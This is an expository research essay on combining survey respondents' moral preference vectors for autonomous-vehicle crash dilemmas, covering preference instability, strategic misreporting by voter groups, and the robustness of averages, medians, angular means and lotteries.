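How far an average moves depends on which way people change their answers, as well as how many do. Suppose 140 of 1,000 voters switch sides on a dilemma between two surveys. The typical net change is √140, or about 12 votes, if each is equally likely to switch in either direction, but 140 votes if they all switch the same way.

Independent lapses mostly cancel like this, but they also shorten a voter's fitted vector, so people who lapse often have less influence. In an example with one feature, many answers per person, and true weights of 1 or −1, a voter who mistakenly reverses 5% of their answers gets a fitted weight of size 0.87, and one who reverses 15% gets a weight of size 0.64. If 52% of voters favour x and lapse 15% of the time, while the other 48% favour y and lapse 5% of the time, the true average favours x by 0.04, but the fitted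 average favours y by 0.08. Clayton and colleagues likewise find that correcting for random reversals usually strengthens a survey's average effects but sometimes weakens them or changes their sign. Their correction needs an estimate of the lapse rate, which a vehicle survey could get by showing people the same dilemma twice.

If every voter's preferences shift by the same amount, the average shifts by that amount too. In the three-voter example, the vehicle stays on course and kills three passengers because the average weights are −0.4 per passenger and −0.8 per pedestrian. If a widely reported crash lowered everyone's passenger weight by 0.15, the scores would become −1.65 for staying and −1.6 for swerving, and the vehicle would swerve.

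When voters simplify their preferences, the result can change even if nobody changes their mind about what matters most. Suppose 70% of voters have weights of −0.55 per passenger and −0.45 per pedestrian, and the other 30% have the reverse. The average is (−0.52, −0.48), so a vehicle that must kill either two passengers or three pedestrians kills the passengers. If every voter then shifts to −0.8 for their main concern and −0.2 for the other, the average becomes (−0.62, −0.38) and the vehicle kills the pedestrians. If the two groups were the same size, their shifts would cancel and the average would stay the same.

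The published kidney results are not enough to separate these effects on the average. Agreement declined over time, which suggests that some preferences really changed, but the results don't show whether they changed in the same direction. The data are public, so a researcher could take the 132 people who completed all five sessions, average their weights for each session, and check whether the direction of the average changed more than random error would explain. Comparing the two answers within each session would give the rate of momentary lapses.

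Studies of population averages in other fields have had mixed results. In *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, Meier and Sprenger followed about 1,400 people over two years, asking them to choose between earlier and later payments. The overall pattern of choices did not change, although some individuals' choices did. Kessels (2023), in a study of vaccine priorities, reports that earlier retests, mostly about environmental policy, found broadly similar preferences each time. *Stability of willingness-to-pay for coastal management* reports instead that studies with one retest generally find significant differences. An average can therefore be steady, but a developer would have to check that it is.

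### Lapse or change of mind?

Keswani and colleagues want an AI system to follow legitimate changes in people's preferences, such as those from reflection or new information, and to ignore arbitrary ones caused by tiredness or inattention. People's choices alone rarely show which kind of change has occurred.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, looked for signs that people change their moral judgments because of reasoning. They gave 288 people six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five, and asked again 6–8 days later. On average, 14% of the ratings switched between "should" and "should not". In a third round a week later, with 241 of the same people, those who had switched once were more likely to switch again, returning to their original side. People who reported changing their minds after thinking about or discussing a dilemma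 accounted for only about a fifth of the switches. Most of the changes therefore look more like wavering than new convictions.

A participant might choose one patient on Monday and the other on Friday. Keswani and colleagues leave open which choice the system should learn from, because the answer depends on why the choice changed.

Following the earlier choice makes sense if people who used fewer features in later sessions were tired and saving effort, because their first answers would then reflect fuller deliberation. Later answers may also be less trustworthy because AI systems may themselves influence people's preferences, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. If people grow used to whatever their vehicles do, a developer who always follows the latest survey is partly measuring the effect of having followed the previous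 one.

But people may also discover what they think by making choices, starting with a complicated rule and dropping the considerations that turn out not to matter to them. If so, their later, simpler answers are better formed. The participants' own accounts are weak evidence against this. When Keswani and colleagues asked people to score how much each feature had influenced them, the scores of those with the most stable answers differed most from the weights fitted to their choices, apparently because these people considered more features important than they actually used. But the difference between groups was borderline, and it disappeared when people ranked the features instead.

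Averaging a person's answers from two sessions is best if their real preference stayed the same, because each answer is then a noisy measurement of that preference. If they changed their mind between sessions, the average represents a view they didn't hold at either session.

A developer could also reasonably use neither answer yet. People who weigh many features and keep changing their answers may not have settled preferences. The developer could ask them more questions, or show them their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong add that two incompatible judgments about the same act cannot both be correct, so without a way to tell which one is, it is unclear whether either deserves trust.

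The choice of which session's answers to use often matters less for a large electorate than for one person. If the changes are independent lapses that are equally common in every session, the average of everyone's first answers will be almost the same as the average of their last answers. But if everyone has drifted by d, using the latest answers moves the average by d, and using the mean of two sessions moves it by d/2. Because few changes last, the safest default seems to be to pool a person's answers from the same week or two, and to replace them with later answers only when a change persists and the person endorses it.

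### From kidneys to vehicles

No published study appears to have asked the same people the same vehicle dilemmas on different days. *Null hypothesis significance testing vs. Bayesian inference using generalized linear mixed models* describes the experiment closest in subject. Participants decided whether a vehicle should sacrifice its passenger or three people crossing the road. They answered three such dilemmas in a row, some with at most seven seconds to decide and others after waiting at least a minute, and did not return for a retest. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's dilemmas, in which one death prevents five, are probably the best available guide.

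The kidney percentages may be too high or too low for vehicles. Keswani and colleagues chose the six repeated comparisons after a pilot study, to cover a wide range of disagreement between people, so those comparisons are not a typical sample even of kidney decisions. Many Moral Machine dilemmas involve fewer trade-offs than the kidney comparisons. People would probably answer more consistently when choosing whether a vehicle hits one person or five than when choosing whether it hits a man or a woman.

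On the other hand, the people who stay in a repeated survey tend to be the consistent ones. In *Preference Stability and Choice Consistency in Discrete Choice Experiments*, respondents who opted to take a retest had already given more consistent answers the first time. Keswani and colleagues removed everyone who failed an attention check and kept only 29% of their participants. Casual visitors to a website may well have less stable preferences. Keswani and colleagues also mention as a limitation that their participants were laypeople, who may judge differently from doctors, but this is less of a problem for vehicles because the average is supposed to represent the public.

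The greatest gap is in the time covered, since eight days is very short compared with the working life of a car. Schaafsma, Brouwer and colleagues (2014) repeated a willingness-to-pay survey after a year and found that people made the same choice only 57% of the time. Changes in circumstances may matter more than the passage of time, and Kessels notes that only a handful of retests have followed a radical change in circumstances. Most people who answered the Moral Machine's questions had probably never ridden in a driverless car. Once they share the road with driverless cars every day, their views of passengers and pedestrians could all shift in the same direction.

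## What happens when participants misreport to steer the average?

False answers in a new survey can also move the average. Moral Machine visitors had little reason to lie, since the website existed to study people's judgments, and Noothigattu and colleagues only later realised that its data could be used to automate decisions. Participants in a follow-up survey would know what their answers were for. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats people who supply preference data as strategic once they understand how a system combines it.

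### What one person can do

Suppose N people report vectors and one of them wants the average to equal t. If the other reports add to S, she can report Nt − S, which makes the average (S + Nt − S)/N = t. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, call a rule arbitrarily manipulable if a single voter can do this whatever the others report. Averaging without a norm bound is the standard example.

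In the three-voter example, Ana wants the average to match her own weights of −0.4 per passenger and −0.4 per pedestrian. Ben's and Carla's vectors add up to (−0.8, −2.0), so she reports (−1.2, −1.2) − (−0.8, −2.0) = (−0.4, 0.8). Her report implies that she welcomes pedestrian deaths, and the vehicle now swerves, as she wanted. Among 1.3 million voters, she would have to report weights in the hundreds of thousands to do the same, which a simple check would catch.

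A norm bound removes this power, but a voter can still gain by exaggerating. Suppose each of the three voters may report any vector of length up to 1.5. Staying on course leads by a total of 1.2, so Ana must raise her margin for swerving from 0.4 to more than 1.6 to change the outcome. Scaling her honest vector up to length 1.5 raises her margin to only 1.06. If she also changes its direction and reports (−1.25, 0.83), which has length 1.5, her margin rises to 5.4, the largest that any permitted report can give, and the vehicle swerves.

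Ben has the same incentive and Carla has the opposite one. If all three act on their incentives, each contributes a margin of 5.4, and swerving wins by two votes to one. When everyone knows which dilemma is coming, strategic reporting turns the average into a majority vote, and Carla's much stronger preference no longer gets extra weight.

The incentive to misreport exists wherever people average numbers. As *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) points out, anyone who finds an average too high can lower it by reporting less than they believe. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (2025) gives an example in which voters divide a grant budget. One voter wants to split the money 75–25 between two projects and another wants 0–100, so the mean is 37.5–62.5. If the first voter claims to want 100–0, the mean becomes 50–50, which is closer to the split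 they want.

### A game between two groups

A survey produces a single vector that is used for every dilemma, so a report that wins one choice may lose others. Feffer and colleagues model this trade-off as a game between their majority and minority. Each group may report any vector of length 1 and wants the average to point as closely as possible in the direction of its true vector. If differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, getting the average as close as possible also maximises the share of choices that go the group's way.

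The majority can always get exactly the direction it wants. Let a be the majority's report, d the minority's report and t the majority's true vector. The average is (1 − α)a + αd, where α is the minority's share of the population, and the majority needs this to equal Lt for some positive length L. It must therefore report

a = (Lt − αd)/(1 − α),

which has length 1 if

L = α(d·t) + √(α²(d·t)² + 1 − 2α).

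Since α is less than a half, 1 − 2α is positive, so the square root is larger than the absolute value of α(d·t), and L is positive whatever the minority reports. For example, suppose a 30% minority reports (0, 1) and the majority wants (1, 0). Then L = √0.4 ≈ 0.63, and the majority reports (0.90, −0.43). The average is 0.7 × (0.90, −0.43) + 0.3 × (0, 1) ≈ (0.63, 0).

The minority has less power because its contribution to the average has length α, which is shorter than the majority's 1 − α. If the majority's report is fixed, the minority can turn the average by at most arcsin(α/(1 − α)), which it achieves with a report at right angles to the resulting average. This limit comes from the same right-angled triangle that limits how far one voter can rotate the average.

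### Where the reports settle

In any equilibrium, the average must point along the majority's true vector, because otherwise the majority could change its report and get there. The minority must also be unable to pull the average any closer to its own true vector. Both conditions hold when the groups report as follows:

- The minority reports a vector at right angles to the majority's true vector, on the minority's own side.
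- The majority reports its true vector tilted away from the minority by arcsin(α/(1 − α)).

The minority then shifts the average as far as it can toward its own preferences, which brings the average exactly back to the majority's true vector. The vehicle therefore ranks every pair of options as the majority does, and the minority loses every pair on which the two groups disagree. If both groups had reported truthfully and their vectors were at right angles, a 30% minority would have won 26% of those pairs.

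In equilibrium, the minority submits the same report whether its true vector is 20° or 120° from the majority's, so the data no longer show how much the groups disagree. The two reports also partly cancel, leaving an average of length √(1 − 2α), which is easier to rotate than one of full length.

This equilibrium exists only if the angle between the true vectors is less than 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)). This limit is 154.6° for α = 0.3 and 138.2° for α = 0.4.

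| Minority's share | Largest turn | Equilibrium if the true vectors are closer than | Length of the average in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.4° | 173.6° | 0.89 |
| 30% | 25.4° | 154.6° | 0.63 |
| 40% | 41.8° | 138.2° | 0.45 |
| 49% | 73.9° | 106.1° | 0.14 |

Beyond the limit, the minority can exploit the majority's tilt. Suppose the true vectors point in almost opposite directions, like two hands of a clock. When the majority tilts its report away from the minority's true vector, the report moves closer to that vector from the other side. The minority then does better by pulling the average around that way.

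When the angle is exactly at the limit, the minority does equally well by pulling either way, but only one of the two pulls gives the majority its preferred direction. Feffer and colleagues conclude that there is no equilibrium here. By their own definition, that pull does produce an equilibrium, because neither group could do better by changing its report. The correction affects only this one angle.

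### When the reports never settle

Suppose the minority makes up 40% of the population and the true vectors are 170° apart, which is beyond the limit of 138.2°. Put the majority's true vector at 0° and the minority's at 170°, and let the groups take turns choosing their best reply:

| Step | Majority's report | Minority's report | Direction of the average | Disputed pairs the minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
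| Both truthful | 0° | 170° | 18.6° | 11% |
| Minority replies | 0° | 131.8° | 41.8° | 25% |
| Majority replies | −29.8° | 131.8° | 0° | 0% |
| Minority replies | −29.8° | −161.6° | −71.6° | 36% |
| Majority replies | 12.1° | −161.6° | 0° | 0% |
| Minority replies | 12.1° | 144.0° | 54.0° | 32% |
| Majority replies | −23.1° | 144.0° | 0° | 0% |

The replies approach a loop in which the average points to 0°, 61°, 0° and −61° in turn. Each step reverses about a third of all choices, although nobody's real preferences have changed. When the minority pulls the average to the negative side, the vehicle also makes choices that both groups oppose. At −71.6°, the average goes against both groups on all of the 5.6% of pairs where their real preferences agree.

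Below the limit, the same procedure settles quickly. With a 30% minority at right angles to the majority, the average is 25.4° from the majority's true vector after the minority's first reply, 2.6° after its second and less than 0.03° after its third.

Real groups might never take turns like this. In a one-time survey, each group would have to guess the other's report. If the groups may choose their reports at random, an equilibrium does exist, by a theorem that Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952, but chance would then partly determine how the vehicles behave.

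### How much depends on the assumptions?

Feffer and colleagues work in two dimensions. This restriction is harmless because, as they prove, any equilibrium with more features lies in the plane that contains the two true vectors. If the majority's report were outside that plane, the minority could gain by pulling the average directly towards its own vector.

The assumption that differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction matters more for the limits than for the majority's victory. If the average matches the majority's true vector, the majority gets its preferred option in every dilemma, however often each one occurs. The limit of 138.2° depends on measuring success by angle, and a minority that cared mainly about a few common dilemmas would choose different reports.

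#### Knowing what others will report

A voter can stretch an honest vector to the maximum length without knowing the other reports, because this always brings the average's direction closer to the voter's own, but tilting a report requires a guess about the others. Suppose a 30% minority is 45° from the majority and reports truthfully, but the majority expects it to exaggerate and tilts its own report by 25.4°. The average overshoots the majority's true vector by 5.9°, and the vehicle goes against both groups' preferences in 3.3% of all pairs. The majority still does better than if it had reported honestly, which would have left the average 13.1° from its true vector.

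*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) suggests that people may have less incentive to manipulate when they know little about other voters' preferences or the voting rule. A developer could therefore discourage misreporting by withholding interim results. Keeping the rule itself secret would be harder to justify because it determines who dies in a crash.

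#### Acting without collusion

Feffer and colleagues argue informally that their results don't require group members to coordinate. They reason that if everyone knows the average's direction and the group sizes, each person who maximises their own payoff also maximises the group's. This argument supports the majority's victory but not the absence of equilibria, because a change can benefit a group only if many members make it together.

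Suppose the same two groups, 170° apart, have 600 majority voters who each report −41.8° and 400 minority voters who each report 90°. The average points to 0°, as the majority wants. One minority voter can turn it by only about a tenth of a degree, and a report of 90° already pulls it toward the minority's true vector. If all 400 switched to −173.6°, the average would move to −83.6°, which is 106.4° from their true vector instead of 170°. But nobody gains by switching alone, so these reports are an equilibrium among individuals. The endless revisions in the table require a minority that acts as a bloc, for example through a party or a campaign.

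#### Groups whose members differ

Feffer and colleagues say that the problems they identify do not simply disappear when preferences vary within groups. A small extension of their model supports this claim. Suppose 1,001 voters all have different true vectors, which lie in one plane and within 90° of the middle voter's. In one equilibrium, the middle voter reports truthfully, the 500 voters on one side all report a vector at right angles to the middle voter's, and the 500 on the other side all report the opposite vector. These 1,000 reports cancel, and the average points along the middle voter's vector.

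This outcome is fragile, even if it seems a reasonable compromise, because the average has a length of only 1/1,001. If one of the 1,000 others stayed at home, the average would turn by 45° and reverse a quarter of all choices. Real voters would not have the exact knowledge this equilibrium requires. Still, the example shows how strategic reports can remove the protection a large electorate normally gives against small changes.

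### When people only answer questions

Moral Machine visitors chose between pictures rather than reporting a vector. To isolate the effect of averaging, Feffer and colleagues assume that people report their vectors directly. But someone choosing between pictures can still submit a false vector by answering each question as a person with that vector would. If many people do this, the average moves even though each fitted vector is inaccurate.

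In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) analyse this kind of lying. In their model, each participant has a vector of limited length and answers pairwise questions according to either that vector or a false one. They show that existing ways of learning from diverse feedback are not strategyproof, meaning that a participant can sometimes gain by lying.

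One of their examples has two participants, with true vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two options, with features (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0). If both participants answer honestly, the first option wins with a total score of 1 against 0.75, and the first participant gets a utility of 0.5. If that participant instead answers as though their vector were (1, −1), the totals become 0.5 and 0.75, so the second option wins. The first participant's utility rises to 0.75, while the other participant's falls from 0.5 to zero.

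Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a single liar can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. The liar claims to care strongly about a feature that nobody cares about, so no one else's answers offset the claim. For a plain average over many people, this works only if the options differ enormously in that feature, because one person's capped vector can overturn only a small total lead. Moral Machine dilemmas have at most five characters on each side, so a single liar would have much less influence.

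Strategyproof methods, which remove the incentive to misreport, can guarantee at most 1/k of the best possible average utility when there are k participants. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which in this setting implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a median-based method to get closer to both strategyproofness and high average utility, but only under extra assumptions about which outcomes are possible.

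#### Can people still exaggerate?

With pairwise questions, people can express the strength of a preference only through how consistently they answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues examine how this affects a single model fitted to everyone's pooled answers. They assume that the model chooses at random, with higher-scoring options more likely to be chosen, and that each type of dilemma is as common in the survey as it will be when the model is used.

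If people answer more consistently when they care more, a participant always gains by answering as though their preferences were stronger. A larger exaggeration always does slightly better, so there is no best lie. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that answering honestly is the best strategy if everyone always picks the option they prefer, even when the preference is slight. The model then in effect settles each dilemma by following a randomly drawn participant, so a false answer only reduces support for the option that the liar prefers.

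This guarantee does not cover preference averaging, in which the vehicle always takes the highest-scoring option and every voter has a separate vector. Capping vector length limits exaggeration, since most people who answer only 14 questions reach the maximum anyway, but participants can change the direction of their vectors. Someone who wants vehicles to protect passengers could claim to prefer killing two pedestrians to killing one. That dilemma involves no passengers, but the answer makes pedestrian deaths count for less, so the vehicle becomes more likely to swerve into pedestrians to save its passengers.

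Voters have something to gain from misreporting. When Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted individual vectors to four datasets, Moral Machine participants' preferences differed in direction, while preferences in the data on kidney patients and food donations differed mostly in strength.

#### Evidence from leaderboards

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested strategic voting on more than 100,000 real votes from LMArena, a language-model leaderboard. They added simulated votes designed to promote one model, up to about 10% of the original number. The most successful attack raised a model by 20 places, and 23 of the 55 models could rise by more than ten places. Gains of two or three places needed less than 2% of the votes.

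Many of the added votes compared two models other than the one whose rank they were meant to change. These votes worked because a model's rank depends on its competitors' scores, much as a false answer about pedestrians changes how a vehicle treats passengers. The experiment shows that people can manipulate the result even when they must choose between two options, but it does not show how often they try.

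Preference averaging gives each participant one capped vector, however many questions they answer, whereas people can gain influence on the leaderboard by voting more often. The limit on how far replacing voters can move the average also applies to misreporting, so overturning a margin of 0.02 in an electorate the size of the Moral Machine's would again take at least 13,038 people. This protection depends on whether the organiser can tell participants apart. On a website open to anonymous visitors, one person with enough false identities could supply all 13,038 vectors.

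## Would another way of combining the vectors be steadier?

Some ways of combining vectors resist extreme and false reports better than averaging does. Statisticians measure this resistance by the breakdown point, the smallest share of reports that someone must control to move the result as far as they like. For the mean of N reports it is 1/N, effectively zero in a large survey, because a single vector can move the mean anywhere if it is long enough. For the median of a list of numbers it is 1/2, because the median stays within the range of the numbers from honest voters as long as they supply more than half of the list.

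A developer also has to check how the result changes as groups slowly grow or shrink, whether people gain by misreporting their preferences, and whether the vehicle follows a preference that every voter shares. Averaging always passes the last test because it satisfies consistency.

### Shortening or discarding extreme reports

The simplest fix keeps the average but limits the length of each vector. Rescaling replaces β with β/‖β‖, which gives every vector length 1. Clipping replaces β with β·min(1, C/‖β‖), which shortens vectors longer than C and leaves the others alone. Rescaling can exaggerate small changes in weak preferences. If a voter's only non-zero weight changes from 0.01 to −0.01, their preferences have barely changed, but their rescaled vector reverses direction. Clipping avoids this. Neither method changes the sign of any voter's margin, so both still respect unanimous preferences.

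Even if no vector is longer than 1, a large enough group of voters can reverse the average's direction. Suppose the honest voters' average has length L, and a share s of the electorate reports vectors of length 1 pointing the opposite way. The direction reverses when s is greater than (1 − s)L, or s > L/(1 + L). That is a third of the electorate if L is 0.5, but 9% if L is 0.1 and 1% if L is 0.01. A cap on length therefore protects a population that broadly agrees much better than a divided one.

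A trimmed mean discards extreme reports instead of shortening them. For each weight, the developer sorts the N reported values w₁ ≤ w₂ ≤ … ≤ w_N, drops the k lowest and the k highest, and averages the rest:

(w₍k+1₎ + … + w₍N−k₎)/(N − 2k).

The trimmed mean has a breakdown point of (k + 1)/N, because k false reports at one end can all be discarded. But trimming can also discard honest reports that are unusual. Suppose voters form two groups that disagree about a weight, and everyone within a group gives the same value. Trimming a share τ at each end removes equal numbers from both groups, so a minority of share α counts as (α − τ)/(1 − 2τ). With 10% trimming at each end, a 30% minority counts as 25%, and a 10% minority is ignored.

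### Two kinds of median

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each weight separately. In the three-voter example, the passenger weights are −0.4, −0.5 and −0.3 and the pedestrian weights are −0.4, −0.6 and −1.4, so the result is (−0.4, −0.6). Carla could change her pedestrian weight from −1.4 to −14 without changing the result.

The geometric median is the point z that minimises ‖z − β₁‖ + … + ‖z − β_N‖, the sum of its distances to all the voters' vectors. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances, which is why distant vectors affect it so much. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe the geometric median as the point where the voters' pulls cancel out if each voter pulls with the same force from any distance. Moving a voter's vector straight away from the geometric median therefore does not change the median, as *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof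 facility location* (2020) points out.

In the example, the geometric median is Ben's vector. Ana's and Carla's vectors pull the median in nearly opposite directions, so their combined pull is only 0.69, and moving the median away from Ben's vector would take a pull greater than 1. The median stays there even if Carla multiplies all her weights by ten.

| Rule | Weights per passenger and per pedestrian | Choice |
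|---|---|---|
| Average | (−0.40, −0.80) | Staying |
| Average after rescaling | (−0.52, −0.82) | Staying, narrowly |
| Coordinate-wise median | (−0.40, −0.60) | Tie |
| Geometric median | (−0.50, −0.60) | Swerving |

No minority, even a coordinated one, can move the geometric median arbitrarily far. But the same property can leave an honest minority with no influence. If more than half the voters report the same vector, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median both equal that vector, because the remaining voters are too few to move either one. Feffer and colleagues note that, in their two-group model, the majority wins every dispute under the coordinate-wise median, even if everyone is honest. A group that grows from 49% to 51% of the population goes from losing all disputed pairs to winning all of them.

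Differences within groups soften this jump. For a single weight and two groups whose members' values are normally distributed around −1 and 1, the mean moves by 0.02 near an even split for every percentage point of the population that changes groups. The median moves by 0.028 if the standard deviation within each group is 1, and by 0.088 if it is 0.5. So the median is only a little more sensitive than the mean when the groups overlap a lot, but far more sensitive when members of each group have similar values.

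### Preferences that everyone shares

El-Mhamdi and colleagues use the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) to show a weakness of the coordinate-wise median. If the three features count the children, adults and elderly people that an option saves, each of the three voters values only one group. For each weight, one voter reports 1 and the other two report 0, so every median is 0 and the result is the zero vector. The software then gives the same score to saving one person from each group and saving nobody, although all three voters prefer the first option by a margin of 1.

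A small error makes this worse. If the fitted vectors contain −0.1 in place of every 0, the coordinate-wise median becomes (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1) and the vehicle saves nobody, even though every voter still favours the other option by 0.8. Trimmed means can fail in the same way because they also treat each weight separately. The geometric median of the original three vectors is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the same as the mean. The geometric median is always a weighted average of the voters' vectors, so it never goes against a unanimous preference.

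Fitting one model to everyone's pooled answers doesn't guarantee that unanimous preferences are respected either. According to *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), a paper on training language models, an optimally fitted linear model can score b above a even when everyone chose a over b. The paper also describes a linear rule, based on Copeland's method, that respects both unanimous and majority preferences. For vehicles, a rule that follows majorities would bring back the jump at 50%.

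### Do medians stop people from lying?

When each voter reports a single number and the result is the median, no voter can gain by misreporting. A voter who wants a lower median cannot lower it by exaggerating how low their own number is, and reporting a number above the median can only raise it. The coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each weight separately, extends this protection to several weights, although El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that a group can still gain by coordinating.

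But this protection relies on each voter wanting the final vector to be as close as possible to their own, whereas a vehicle's choices depend only on the vector's direction. In the three-voter example, the coordinate-wise median of the honest reports produces a tie. If Ana exaggerates her passenger weight from −0.4 to −0.5, the median becomes (−0.5, −0.6) and the vehicle swerves, as she wants. The new median is further from her vector than the old one (0.22 instead of 0.20), but its direction is closer to hers (5° away instead of 11°). Feffer and colleagues are right that nobody gains by lying in their model, because one uniform group always has a majority there, but a voter can gain by lying when there are three different voters.

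The 2025 method by Kleine Buening and colleagues has a similar limitation. It fits a vector to each person's answers, surrounds it with a region of plausible vectors, and forms every coordinate-wise median that those regions allow. It then chooses the behaviour whose worst score over these medians is highest. The amount a person can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of weights and n is the number of answers per person.

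The proof requires the achievable average outcomes to fill a box, so that the system can change one feature without affecting another. A car that must kill either its passengers or some pedestrians cannot do this. Even if it could, with d = 23 weights and n = 14 answers, √(d/n) is about 1.3, which is too large for the guarantee to be of much use.

Voters can also manipulate the geometric median. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that in specially constructed cases there is no limit to how many times closer a voter can bring it to their own vector by lying. They also prove that, with many voters and a smooth spread of opinion, the possible gain has a limit, which depends on how evenly the median resists pulls in different directions. Lying gains almost nothing if the median resists equally in all directions, but the limit on the gain is at least 25% if it resists four times as strongly in one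 direction as in another.

Polarisation causes such differences and can reinforce itself. A voter who lies usually gains most by shifting their reported preferences towards the most polarised issue, which makes the reports more polarised and increases everyone else's incentive to do the same. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest stretching or shrinking some dimensions before taking the median, but they leave open how to find the right amounts.

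### Capping each voter's influence

In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) start by requiring that removing any voter change each output by at most a fixed amount L. This cap means that F malicious voters can shift an output by at most F·L. If the reported values are unbounded, neither the mean nor the median meets this requirement. The median can jump across a wide gap in the reports when one voter leaves.

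Their regularised median chooses the number z that minimises

z²/(2L) + |z − w₁| + … + |z − w_N|.

Without the first term, this would be an ordinary median. The first term pulls the result towards zero like a spring. Suppose each of 1,000 voters reports either −1 or 1, and L is 0.01. The result is then 0.01 times the lead of one side over the other, capped at −1 and 1. As the share of voters reporting 1 grows from 45% to 55%, the result rises steadily from −1 to 1, whereas the ordinary median would jump. But the slope depends on the number of voters. Among a million voters, the same L would let a lead of just 100 move the result all the way to −1 or 1, so a developer would have to lower L as the electorate grew.

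Allouah and colleagues also construct a capped mean, which clips each report to within LN/4 of a regularised median and averages the results. If all reports lie between −Δ and Δ and there are at least 8Δ/L voters, the clipping changes no reports, so the capped mean equals the ordinary mean. With L = 0.01 and weights between −1 and 1, that threshold is 800 voters.

They designed these tools for online ratings, where a single malicious user may be the only person to have scored an item. In simulations with 150 voters and 300 items, their full system with a cap of L = 0.1 performed much better against malicious voters than the same system without a cap, and only slightly worse when everyone was honest. The tools would help a large vehicle survey less, because a norm bound already keeps each voter's effect on the average small. A cap on the weights also doesn't limit how far a result close to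 zero can rotate.

### Averaging angles

*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) defines the angular mean as the direction that minimises the sum of squared angles to the voters' vectors, weighting each group by its share of the population. If two groups' vectors are an angle φ apart and the minority's share is α, the angular mean lies at an angle αφ from the majority's vector. Under the symmetric distribution that Feffer and colleagues use, the minority therefore wins exactly a share α of the disputed pairs, however strongly the groups disagree.

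This makes the angular mean the steadiest fixed vector when group sizes change. The table shows the share of disputed pairs that a group wins when the two groups are 170° apart:

| Rule | Group has 30% of voters | 45% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 4% | 21% | 79% |
| Trimmed mean, 10% at each end | 3% | 18% | 82% |
| Either median | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Angular mean | 30% | 45% | 55% |

Baharav and colleagues prove a more general result for any number of groups and features. The angular mean is never more than (1 − α)·180° from the vector of a group with share α, so that group agrees with the vehicle on at least a share α of all pairs. The angular mean also respects unanimous preferences. If all voters agree on some pair, their vectors lie on the same side of a plane, and the angular mean lies on that side too.

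The angular mean has a serious weakness when groups are almost exactly opposed. With a 70% majority at 0° and a 30% minority at 179°, the mean is 53.7°. If the minority's view turns by 2° to 181°, the shorter way round to it is on the other side, and the mean jumps to −53.7°. This small change reverses 60% of choices, while the ordinary average turns by only 1.5°. Chichilnisky's theorem shows that some kind of jump is unavoidable.

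The angular mean also rewards exaggeration. A 30% minority whose preference is 90° from the majority's moves the result 27° toward its side if it reports honestly, and 51° if it reports 170°. No formula for the result is known, so software has to search for it. The search usually starts from the ordinary average and may fail to find the best direction when voters disagree widely.

### Drawing one voter at random

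Random dictatorship picks one participant by lottery and uses that person's vector. Nobody gains by lying, because a participant's vector matters only if they are picked, and then an honest vector serves them best. A 30% minority gets its way on 30% of disputed pairs on average, and any preference that everyone shares prevails.

The difficulty is deciding how often to draw a voter. If the software draws a new voter for every dilemma, identical cases can get different answers. With a 70–30 split, two vehicles facing the same disputed pair would choose differently 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A single draw makes the vehicles consistent, but one person's preferences then decide every dilemma for the whole fleet. Errors also no longer cancel, so the fleet might follow a vector that the algorithm fitted to 14 hasty answers.

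Feffer and colleagues also mention older objections to such lotteries. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, who studied them in the 1970s, thought they left too much to chance. The economist Richard Zeckhauser doubted that one person's preferences should settle momentous social decisions, and choosing who dies in a crash is surely such a decision.

### Several models instead of one

Noothigattu and colleagues summarise all voters in a single model and leave open whether a mixture would do better. A mixture would sort voters into a few clusters and store each cluster's mean vector and share of the population. A car could evaluate five vectors almost as fast as one, and the clusters would reveal any large opposed factions.

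The software would still need a way to turn several vectors into one decision. If it averages the clusters' scores, weighted by their shares, it gets the same score as under the overall average, so the mixture changes nothing. If each cluster casts votes in proportion to its size, the strength of preferences no longer counts, and with two clusters the larger one always wins, as it does under a median. The choice of voting rule would also matter, which it doesn't with a single model.

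Drawing a cluster at random keeps the proportional shares of random dictatorship and removes most of the error in individual vectors, but identical cases can still get different answers. People could also shift their cluster's mean by exaggerating, so the method would lose random dictatorship's guarantee of honesty. Clustering adds its own instability, because a new survey may divide the same population differently.

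### Choosing a rule

The evidence so far suggests that the choice between fixed vectors often matters little. Baharav and colleagues fitted one vector for each of 137 countries in the Moral Machine data. The average, geometric median and angular mean of those vectors were all within 1° of each other, which corresponds to disagreement on about 0.5% of pairs. The gap was wider among the 404 individual participants in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, where the combined vectors were up to 5.7° apart, corresponding to disagreement on about 3% of pairs.

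The differences grew when Baharav and colleagues kept only the two features that divided voters most, which in the Moral Machine data were the numbers of large women and male executives. The average then agreed with the worst-served country on only about 0.3% of pairs, and the angular mean on about 1.4%. Both figures are small because a proportional share for one country out of 137 is only 0.7%.

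A rule called Proportional Sequential Borda reached 22%. It ranks a batch of options by repeatedly picking the Borda winner and then reducing the influence of the voters who contributed most to that win. This would not help a vehicle, which needs only the first option, because the first option is the ordinary Borda winner.

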